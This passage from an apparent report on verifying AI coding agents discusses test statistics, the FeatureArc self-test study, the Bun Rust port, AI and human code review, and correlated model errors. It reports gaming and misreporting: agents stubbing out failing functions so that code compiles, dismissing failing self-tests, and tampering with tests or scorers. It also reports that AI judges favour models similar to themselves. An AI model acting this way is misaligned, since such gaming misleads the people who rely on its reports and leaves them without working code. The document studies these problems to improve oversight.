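People also write defective code, but for most of these measures there is no fair comparison between people and models. Veracode compares models only with one another. Sonatype's 27.8% has no obvious human equivalent, since a programmer would normally choose from a list of existing versions.

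SusVibes can't show whether agents write more or less secure code than people, because Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks on which a human programmer had written a working feature with a security flaw. The original programmers' first versions would therefore score 100% for working code and 0% for security. An agent that scores 24% for security beats those versions, but only because the benchmark leaves out every feature that a person got right the first time.

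SWE-bench's test selection favours the human patches, which pass by design because the benchmark's makers used those patches to decide which tests a correct solution should pass. METR's 68% is more informative, since the reviewers judged human and AI patches without knowing which was which. But the human patches had already been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, while the AI patches were first attempts.

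The experiment by Perry and colleagues had a human comparison group, but the AI assistant it tested predated coding agents. An updated version of the experiment would give programmers and agents the same unpublished tasks and the same chance to revise, and reviewers would grade the code without knowing whether a programmer or an agent wrote it.

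## What a passing test shows

Most of the failure rates in the previous section came from running tests, and a coding agent usually stops when its own tests pass. In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A commentary on the remark, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that he allowed exceptions in the same essay. For instance, if a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all.

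That exception rarely helps. A refund on a £100 payment can be any of 10,000 amounts in whole pence, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The shop's faulty code would handle all 10,000 correctly, because the fault only appears with a second refund. There are 100 million combinations of two refunds and a trillion of three, so testers soon have to settle for a sample.

### How much a sample of passing tests rules out

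Write *f* for the share of real inputs on which a program fails. If a tester draws *n* inputs at random, the chance that the program passes on all of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The approximation is poor for very small *n*, so the first two rows of this table use the exact formula.

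| Random tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

If the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the program's failure rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on how good the program was likely to be before anyone tested it.

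By the same formula, a program whose failure rate is exactly at the bound has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next *n* uses. So a shop that has tested 300 refunds without a failure can't rule out about three wrong refunds in the next 300.

Even this holds only if the tester draws inputs independently and in the proportions in which they occur in real use. Suppose one refund request in 50 takes the total refunded above the payment. A random sample of 300 real requests, each tested with its payment history, would miss all such cases only about once in 430 tries, but 300 tests of single refunds would miss them every time. The assumption also fails for security, because a dishonest customer who discovers the fault will choose inputs that trigger it.

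The program must also stay the same, because a pass applies only to the version tested. The oracle must be correct too, because even a perfect random sample doesn't help if the tester records wrong refunds as passes.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied the same model to systems such as aircraft controls. These systems must usually have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for ten hours, testers would have to run the system for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before they could expect to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

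Statistical testing is impractical for life-critical software even if programmers fix faults as they find them. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly finds that the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". The safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

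A shop can accept a much higher failure rate than an airline. If it would tolerate one wrong refund in 10,000, it needs 30,000 passing tests. A computer can run these quickly, but checking whether each answer is right is harder. A person who checked one a minute would need 500 hours, so the shop needs an automated oracle, and someone has to make sure the oracle is correct.

### Why an agent's own tests are weaker evidence

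An agent testing its own code normally picks a few cases that seem relevant and works out the expected results from its own understanding of the request. The 3/*n* bound holds only for inputs drawn at random from real use, so it doesn't apply to these self-tests, however many there are.

As with a work report, how much a passing self-test should change a reader's mind depends on how often wrong code passes too:

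odds after the pass = odds before × (chance that right code passes ÷ chance that wrong code passes).

Odds here are the chance that the code is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The self-test can be a good check for slips, such as typing "less than" instead of "more than". That slip would have made the refund program let the £120 request through, the test would have failed, and the agent would have fixed the code. The test is nearly worthless for catching a misreading, because the code and the test both follow the same wrong rule and the test will pass. An agent that tests as it goes removes many of its slips before anyone else sees the patch, so misreadings probably make up a larger share of the remaining faults.

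### FeatureArc

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful self-tests are in practice. Its benchmark has 73 tasks from the histories of 53 real software projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each task follows one feature through two to ten stages, in the order the original developers extended it. The agent receives a specification for the first stage, including the names and error messages it must use, and writes the code. It then receives the next specification and builds on its own earlier work in the same session.

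After each stage, hidden tests check the new behaviour and whatever worked before. The agent never receives the results, and nobody fixes its mistakes between stages. A final set of hidden tests covers the whole feature. Ten agents attempted every task, for a total of 730 runs and 2,630 stages.

The last two columns of the table below cover all stages and count only the hidden tests of new behaviour. (Two of the agents not shown had fewer than 20 stages that ended on a failing self-test, too few for a useful rate.)

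| Agent's model | Passed the first stage | Passed the whole feature | Passed hidden tests after a passing self-test | Passed hidden tests after a failing self-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% | 52.6% | 41.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.4% | 31.5% | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.2% | 19.2% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
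| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% | 41.5% | 32.4% |
| All ten agents | 62.7% | 28.5% | 52.7% | 45.2% |

The success rate fell from 62.7% on the first stage to 28.5% on the whole feature. Agents completed 44.4% of the two-stage features but only 1.5% of those with five or more stages.

Agents ended 73.8% of stages on a passing self-test. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. A passing self-test therefore raised the odds of correctness from 1.02 to 1.11, a factor of about 1.1. The factor is small because about 77% of the correct stages ended on a passing self-test, and so did about 70% of the wrong ones. A report of "done" from the imaginary agent in the first section, which gives one after every correct patch and a third of the faulty ones, would multiply the odds by 3.

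The last self-test by Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, gave almost no information about how well its code would do. Kimi K3's code did slightly better after a failing self-test than after a passing one.

After a failed stage, only 24.5% of stages with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues describe the self-test as least reliable at this point. A false pass is most likely then, but mainly because the code is usually wrong. Only 22.6% of all stages that followed a failure passed the hidden tests, so a passing self-test again multiplied the odds of passing them by about 1.1. A passing self-test is roughly as uninformative after a failure as at any other time, but a reader who trusted it would be wrong more often.

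The multiplier of 1.1 measures how useful the final passing result is to somebody deciding whether to accept the work. Running tests may still have helped the agent by catching many mistakes along the way, but the benchmark can't show whether it did, because it has no comparison group of agents that couldn't run tests.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test (87.5%), the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. The agent first ran the same test on the code from before the stage in only 23 of those 321, though this simple check would have shown whether the failure was already there. The dismissals may often have been right, since 45.2% of the stages with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests of new behaviour.

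For the same reason, agents missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was a bigger obstacle than repair.

Code can fail even when the agent's own tests cover every requirement. The agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion in the specification in 68.4% of stages, but only 54.9% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues looked at 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the checks covered every criterion, the self-test passed and there was no earlier failure to inherit. In 54.4% of these the cause was wrong logic or a misread specification, and in another 24.3% the agent had missed a case or built only part of what was asked. The refund patch would fit in the first group.

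Wang and colleagues sampled 60 of the disputed stages to check whether the hidden tests unfairly demanded things that no reader could have known. In all 60, the specifications or the existing code supported the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. A specification stated it outright in 34 stages, and it followed from the specifications in 12 and from the existing code in 14. The tests were strict, however, because one failed hidden test was enough to fail a stage. Of the failing stages, 18.1% failed because the hidden tests would not compile against the agent's code, often because a function was missing or misnamed. An agent's own test doesn't catch a wrong name, because it calls the function by the name that the agent gave it.

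There are two other reasons for caution. First, three AI models labelled what agents noticed and dismissed. One of them, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also among the agents tested and belongs to Tencent, where most of the study's authors work. One author labelled a sample of 180 stages without seeing the models' labels and agreed with them in about 90% of cases or more. The pass rates don't depend on these labels. Second, the study tested agents working through several large requests with no human feedback, so a user who tries the feature after each stage should get better results.

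### When independent tests mislead

An agent that misreads a request can repeat the error in its own tests. Hidden tests avoid this problem, but their writers also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues discarded seven of 100 candidate tasks for defects while building FeatureArc, and in five of the seven the final tests required behaviour that no specification mentioned. The hidden tests for a run's last stage also covered only the last extension, so a run could pass them and still fail as a whole, which happened in 69 of 273 cases.

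SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports described earlier, has had both kinds of oracle error, misses and false alarms. METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, picking ones that models often failed, and found that at least 82 (59.4% of those audited and 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. People had selected and reviewed the 500 problems for quality, so a typical company's test suite is unlikely to have far fewer errors.

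An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, which is known as test exploitation. The shop's single test would pass if the program refused requests for exactly £120 and granted everything else, or if it refused all refunds. An agent with access to the test file could change the expected result, and one that can reach the scoring program may not need to write any working code. Keeping the tests hidden stops an agent from tailoring its code to the £120 request, but may not stop it from tampering with the scoring program.

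The result of an evaluation can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores runs in which the model cheated. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026 it obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated the runs with cheating. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. METR does not consider the figures robust, and it regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Still, the highest figure is about 24 times the lowest for the same model behaviour.

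*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives three conditions under which a passing score supports a claim about what an agent can do. The benchmark must match the work the agent will be given, the agent must not have seen the solution before or during the task, and the oracle must reject wrong answers. Each condition can fail on its own, so a better oracle doesn't help if the model memorised the answers. Jarmak also distinguishes whether a test judges code correctly from whether it ran at all, and on the right version of the code. For example, a suite of accurate tests will still report no failures if it silently skips them.

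### Ways to strengthen tests

*Hidden scenarios* describe situations and their proper outcomes. Somebody other than the agent writes them and keeps them outside the code base. The shopkeeper might write: "A customer paid £100 and has had £70 back. She asks for another £60. She should get no more than £30." This takes no programming knowledge, and it draws on the one person who knows what the request meant. But the scenarios only cover situations that the writer thinks of. They also become less useful if the agent learns which one failed and tries again until all of them pass, because it is then fitting its code to them and they are no longer really hidden.

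*Property-based testing* replaces individual expected results with a rule that must hold for every input. The tester writes the rule, and a program tests random inputs to find one that breaks it. For refunds, the rule is that the total paid out never exceeds the payment. Suppose the program generates pairs of requests, each for a random amount between zero and the full payment. The faulty code grants both requests, and their total exceeds the payment half the time. A test of ten random pairs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing the fault.

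One rule is seldom enough. A program that refuses every refund satisfies the rule that total refunds must not exceed the payment, so the tester needs a second rule that the program must grant any refund that fits within the amount remaining. Generating more cases also doesn't test whether a rule matches what the user asked for. If the agent writes the rule and mistakenly limits each refund to the payment instead of limiting the total, code with the same mistake will pass every case the generator can produce.

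*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and flags any disagreement. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only that the two programs should give the same one, so an older version of the software is a convenient oracle. The method can miss faults that both programs share. If two versions each fail on 1% of inputs, they fail together on one input in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but on one in 100 if a single misreading caused both sets of failures. In the second case, differential testing may find nothing. Butler and Finelli concluded that neither experiments nor argument can justify the assumption that separately written versions of very reliable software fail independently. That assumption is even less safe for two attempts by the same model, given how closely Mehta's wrong patches resembled one another.

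*Mutation testing* measures how well a program's tests detect faults. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as deleting a check or replacing "more than" with "at least", and runs the tests on each altered copy. If the tests still pass, they don't detect that fault. Deleting the agent's refund check would make its £120 test fail. Changing the check to refuse refunds of *at least* the payment would not make any test fail, because none of them tries a full refund of exactly £100. But the tool only alters existing code, and the refund code's fault is a missing step. Tests that follow the narrow reading could detect every alteration without ever trying a second refund.

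Like a proof, all four methods need a statement of correct behaviour that didn't come from the agent, whether a scenario, a rule or an old program. Without one, mutation testing can show that a test suite misses faults, but not that its tests expect the correct behaviour.

### The Bun port

Most requests to an agent are for something new and come with no such statement. The 2026 rewrite of Bun had an unusually good one. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript, with over 22 million downloads a month, and agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is a first-hand account by Bun's creator. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so he has strong reason to present the project well, but he also lists its mistakes in detail.

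The old version of Bun defined what the new one should do. The team also had a large test suite, built up over years and written in TypeScript. The tests exercise Bun from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million individual checks. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others reviewing it, and produced a patch of over a million lines in 11 days.

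When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but don't do the functions' work. He had to change the instructions to stop this. Before merging the patch, he checked by hand that the tests were running. According to Sumner, the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

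It would be a mistake to apply 3/*n* to 1.39 million passing checks and conclude that the failure rate is below about two in a million. Programmers chose the tests rather than drawing them at random from real use, and many checks exercise the same code. The agents also kept changing the program until everything passed, so the final clean run was their condition for stopping rather than a fresh sample.

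Users then ran into bugs that the test suite had missed. By July Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked before the port and no longer did), and the team had fixed them all. One came from a placeholder of 64 where the old code had used 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. In another, a step that updates web pages during development was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so it worked in the developers' own builds but failed in the released ones. A third made Bun crash on certain text files with an odd number of bytes.

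The first of these also exposed a fault in the old program that the agents had copied, an index that went one place too far. Comparing the two versions would not have flagged the fault wherever both behaved the same way. Rust revealed it by stopping the program at the error, which the old Mac and Linux builds did not do.

Before the port, the team tested the functions that Bun offers to programs by *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. After the merge, the team also began fuzzing Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files). By July the tool had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing is property-based testing with a very weak rule, that the program must not crash. It suits parsers, but it would miss a bug that makes a shop's software refund £130 on a £100 payment, because that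 bug doesn't cause a crash.

The port has held up reasonably well in use. Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison confirmed in July that his copy of Claude Code contained the new version. Prisma, a database company that runs Bun in its hosting service, repeated a test in which the old version's memory use had passed 900 megabytes within about 100 rounds. The Rust version's memory use levelled off near 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Prisma was launching a product on the new version, so it had an interest in a good result, but anyone can rerun the test.

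The first stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August. Bun (2026) credits it with over 2,900 fixed issues, but Willison noticed that Bun played down the rewrite in the release notes. The team counted those fixes from version 1.3.0, long before the port, so the number is weak evidence of the Rust code's quality. Bun (2026) reports another 202 fixed issues in version 1.4.1, two weeks later, which can include both old and new faults. The next release, according to Bun, fixed two regressions, a hang and some rare crashes. Version 1.4.1 had introduced at least one of those regressions, so that one did not come from the port.

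## Review by people and by other AI models

A reviewer can find a fault that no test triggers, such as the refund function's failure to look up earlier refunds.

Code review began as formal inspection, with assigned roles and a meeting. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research showing that review has since become a quick exchange in which a few colleagues comment on a proposed change. Most of the issues they raise are about how easy the code is to maintain rather than whether it behaves correctly. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team. A project can therefore benefit from reviewers who find few bugs, but someone deciding whether to trust a patch needs to know how many bugs reviewers find.

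That share is hard to measure because nobody knows how many defects a program has. Yang and colleagues searched the histories of popular open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, then traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the merge, and the rest were found later. The figure is rough because the researchers sampled and filtered the two groups differently. It is probably also too high, since it leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote many of them, and reviewers may do better or worse on AI-written code.

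### A company that doubled its output

Reviewers also have more code to read than they used to. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025, and AI was writing about 90% of them.

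| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests before the goal, there were about 310 afterwards. Based on the table's shares, reviewers commented on about 65 of those 310, up from 39 of the original 100, and about 99 had no human review, up from 11.

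Even so, quality may not have dropped. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. After merging an AI-written pull request, authors opened a bug fix in the same code repository within a week more often than after other merges, but they also opened new features more often, by nearly the same margin. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

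The other reading is that review became shallower and faults went unnoticed. An approval without comment looks the same whether the reviewer read every line or none. A patch is reverted only after somebody notices a fault, so one with a hidden fault, like the refund patch, counts as a success until someone finds it. The merge rate was also slightly less steady than the paper's phrase "essentially flat" suggests, since the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Even if the fault *rate* stayed the same, the company would have merged roughly three times as many faults.

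Both readings could be partly right. Review could have become shallower without harming quality if human comments had seldom caught bugs, or if the AI reviewers caught the same ones. The study by He and colleagues had no data on defects, incidents or maintainability, so they couldn't tell whether quality suffered. Tracing later bug reports to the changes that caused them would help, but reviewers choose which changes to comment on and may choose the riskiest, which would skew any comparison with the rest. A better test would be to thoroughly re-review a random sample of patches that were approved without comment. The company could also plant known faults in some patches before review and count how many its reviewers caught.

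Human reviewers seem to be giving code less attention elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for pull requests both with and without traces of AI use. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. This suggests the gap came from who submitted the code rather than how reviewers treated AI-written work.

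### How many bugs AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer receives the diff, often with surrounding files or the project's conventions. It returns a list of findings, each with a location, problem type, severity and description. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scores such lists by *recall*, the share of real issues the reviewer found, and *precision*, the share of its findings that match a real issue.

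Yang and colleagues measured recall on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The agent could explore the project as it stood at the time but was not told that there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes the harness they used, so the results come partly from a vendor, although Anthropic makes the best-performing model.

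The agents' scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private code bases at one company. Only 22.8% of bugs in the private code were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, which explains about a fifth of the drop. Models may also have seen the open-source bugs in training, as with SWE-bench. The lower scores are the better guide for the shop, because its code is private and its fault is hard to see without knowing that customers can ask for refunds more than once.

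Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower recall in *CR-Bench-v2*. They tested eight review agents on 584 pull requests with known defects, derived from SWE-bench, and the best agent found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial product, found 8.1%. The original reviewers had missed all of these defects, so the closest comparison in Yang and colleagues' results is the 64.2% that Opus 5 scored on bugs found after the merge. The comparison is loose because the agents and tasks differ, but it shows that a single recall figure is a poor guide to performance on other code.

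False alarms are harder to count, because a finding that matches no known bug may still be correct. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per pull request. If it wrote as many on sound patches, and ten patches in every 100 contained one fault each, the developer would receive about 600 findings for every 100 patches. About eight of those findings would each point to one of the ten faults. Some of the others would be useful, but she would have to read them to find out which.

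*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests models on reviews that run over several rounds, and it measures precision as well as recall. The best model's F1 score, which combines the two, was slightly above 0.55. If precision and recall were equal, the model would have missed about 45% of the defects, and about 45% of its findings would have matched no defect. The models tested were older than Opus 5.

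An AI review doesn't necessarily help a human reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

### What independence means

Two reviewers are better than one only to the extent that they miss different defects. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, use the standard definition that two events are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Two reviewers' misses are therefore independent if the second is just as likely to miss a defect whether or not the first missed it.

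Suppose each reviewer misses a share *q* of defects. Score a miss as 1 and a find as 0. Each reviewer's average score is then *q*, with variance *q*(1 − *q*). The chance that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together, which equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. If the correlation between the scores is *r*,

chance that both miss = *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*).

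The table shows the result when each reviewer misses 30% of defects.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects and their misses are correlated at *r* = 0.5, both will miss 19.5% of defects. A company that assumed the reviewers were independent would multiply 30% by 30% and expect both to miss only 9%, less than half the actual figure.

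Two reviewers' misses can correlate even if the reviewers have nothing in common. Suppose half of all defects are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 30% overall. But both miss 1% of the easy defects and 25% of the hard ones, an average of 13%, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.19. So some correlation is normal between any two reviewers, and shared training or a shared misreading adds to it.

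### Programs that fail together

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote on each answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

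Six of the programs never failed, and the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed together. The paper's test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests, roughly a tenth as many.

Several programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame. One of their explanations was that testing removes the random slips and leaves the mistakes that people tend to share. An agent's tests of its own code probably have the same effect.

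Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method's reliability might be lower than the theory predicted, not that the method was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They had five agent systems running 23 models write programs from the same specification in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was that many agents took a geometrical shortcut and drew the circle through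 three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, without one very bad program, the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting removed unusual failures much better than shared ones. The experiment used only one specification, which has been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data.

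### Errors that language models share

Language models also often make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both models were wrong, agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had built them.

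The random baseline exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But those are the errors a second opinion needs to catch. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

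Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grading model got too much credit, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. It also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. If that trend has continued, newer AI reviewers will miss fewer faults, but a larger share of the faults they miss will be ones that the agent writing the code also missed.

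None of these percentages can be used as *r* in the formula. The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does report error correlations, but for forecasts of real events. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If the models' errors were as strongly correlated in code review, a second model would be nearly useless. But the correlation between code reviewers could be much lower, because forecasters err together whenever an event surprises everyone.

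### Which second reviewer adds information

Experiments that pair models directly give mixed support to the common advice to have another company's model review code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model wrote solutions to programming problems and another could revise them. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's work, it repaired 26 failing solutions and broke 5 working ones. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.5 repaired 3 and broke 13, leaving Claude's solutions significantly worse than no review, even though the models come from different companies. The paper does not claim a statistically reliable difference between the two pairings' final results. A reviewer has to be good at the task as well as different from the writer, and reporting problems is safer than rewriting the code.

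*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that one review by the writer's own model plus one by a different model covered 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the writer's own model. This is a substantial gain, although the reviewers found the same errors more often than they would by chance. For a single review of code-heavy projects, the writer's own model did slightly better than a different one, with F1 scores of 40.7% and 37.2%, but the different model did much better on documents. A different model therefore seems most useful as an addition to a review by the writer's own model. Models also tend to favour their own work, so the second review is worth having even where the writer's own model scores higher.

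The bugs that people and models miss overlap less. In Yang and colleagues' data, Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed. With half the bugs in each group, the correlation between human and model misses is about 0.17, close to what differences in difficulty alone produced in the example above. Counting the bugs that nobody has found would probably raise it. Together, the reviewers and Opus 5 would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. People were better at spotting maintainability problems, and the agents were better at spotting severe bugs.

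Giving the reviewer tools to run the code should also help, because a program's output doesn't depend on any model's reading of the code. It can therefore correct a mistake that writer and reviewer share about what the code does. But review agents rarely run code. Opus 5 did so in only 9.7% of its turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching. Instructions to explore more thoroughly improved bug detection by up to 5.8% for 10% more money, while using several agents improved it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Even when a reviewer runs the refund code on £70 and then £60 and sees that it pays out £130, the reviewer still has to know that this is wrong.

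Reviewers often take that knowledge from the writer. Yang and colleagues saw agents miss bugs because they trusted a misleading description of the change. If the refund patch is described as "prevents refunds larger than the payment", an AI reviewer using any model can find that the code matches the description. Human reviewers run the same risk when they ask an AI system to explain the code. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The shopkeeper knows what the rule is for and, once told that the program compares each refund with the original payment, can ask what happens when a customer requests a second refund.

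## Formal proof and other results that can be checked mechanically

A second AI model is an uncertain check on the first because the two may make the same mistakes. Checking by calculation avoids this problem. Anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, which is much easier than finding them. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a mathematician, an AI system or a lucky guess. For tasks like this, people can accept work from a source they don't trust if the result is in a form that a small, trusted program can check.

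### Checking one answer at a time

The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan made this a general method in 1989, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Their checker tests a program's answer to one input, not whether the program is right on every input. It may run the program on a few other inputs before accepting or rejecting the answer. With high probability, it must accept if the program is correct on every input and reject if the answer being checked is wrong. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to run faster than any program for the task could, so that it couldn't simply repeat the program's calculation and its mistakes.

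A well-known check of this kind, which the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, is for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose a program reports that the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. Redoing the multiplication in the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers. Freivalds' check draws a random column *r* of *n* zeros and ones, and compares

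*A*(*Br*) with *Cr*.

Each step multiplies a matrix by a single column, so one trial needs at most 3*n*² multiplications. If *C* is right, the two results always agree.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (0, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) and *Cr* is (22, 51), so the check catches the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the check misses the error. The check catches this error only when the second entry of *r* is 1, which has a probability of 1/2.

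The same argument works for any wrong product. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has some entry *d* that isn't zero, say in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then

*d* × *r*ⱼ + (terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ).

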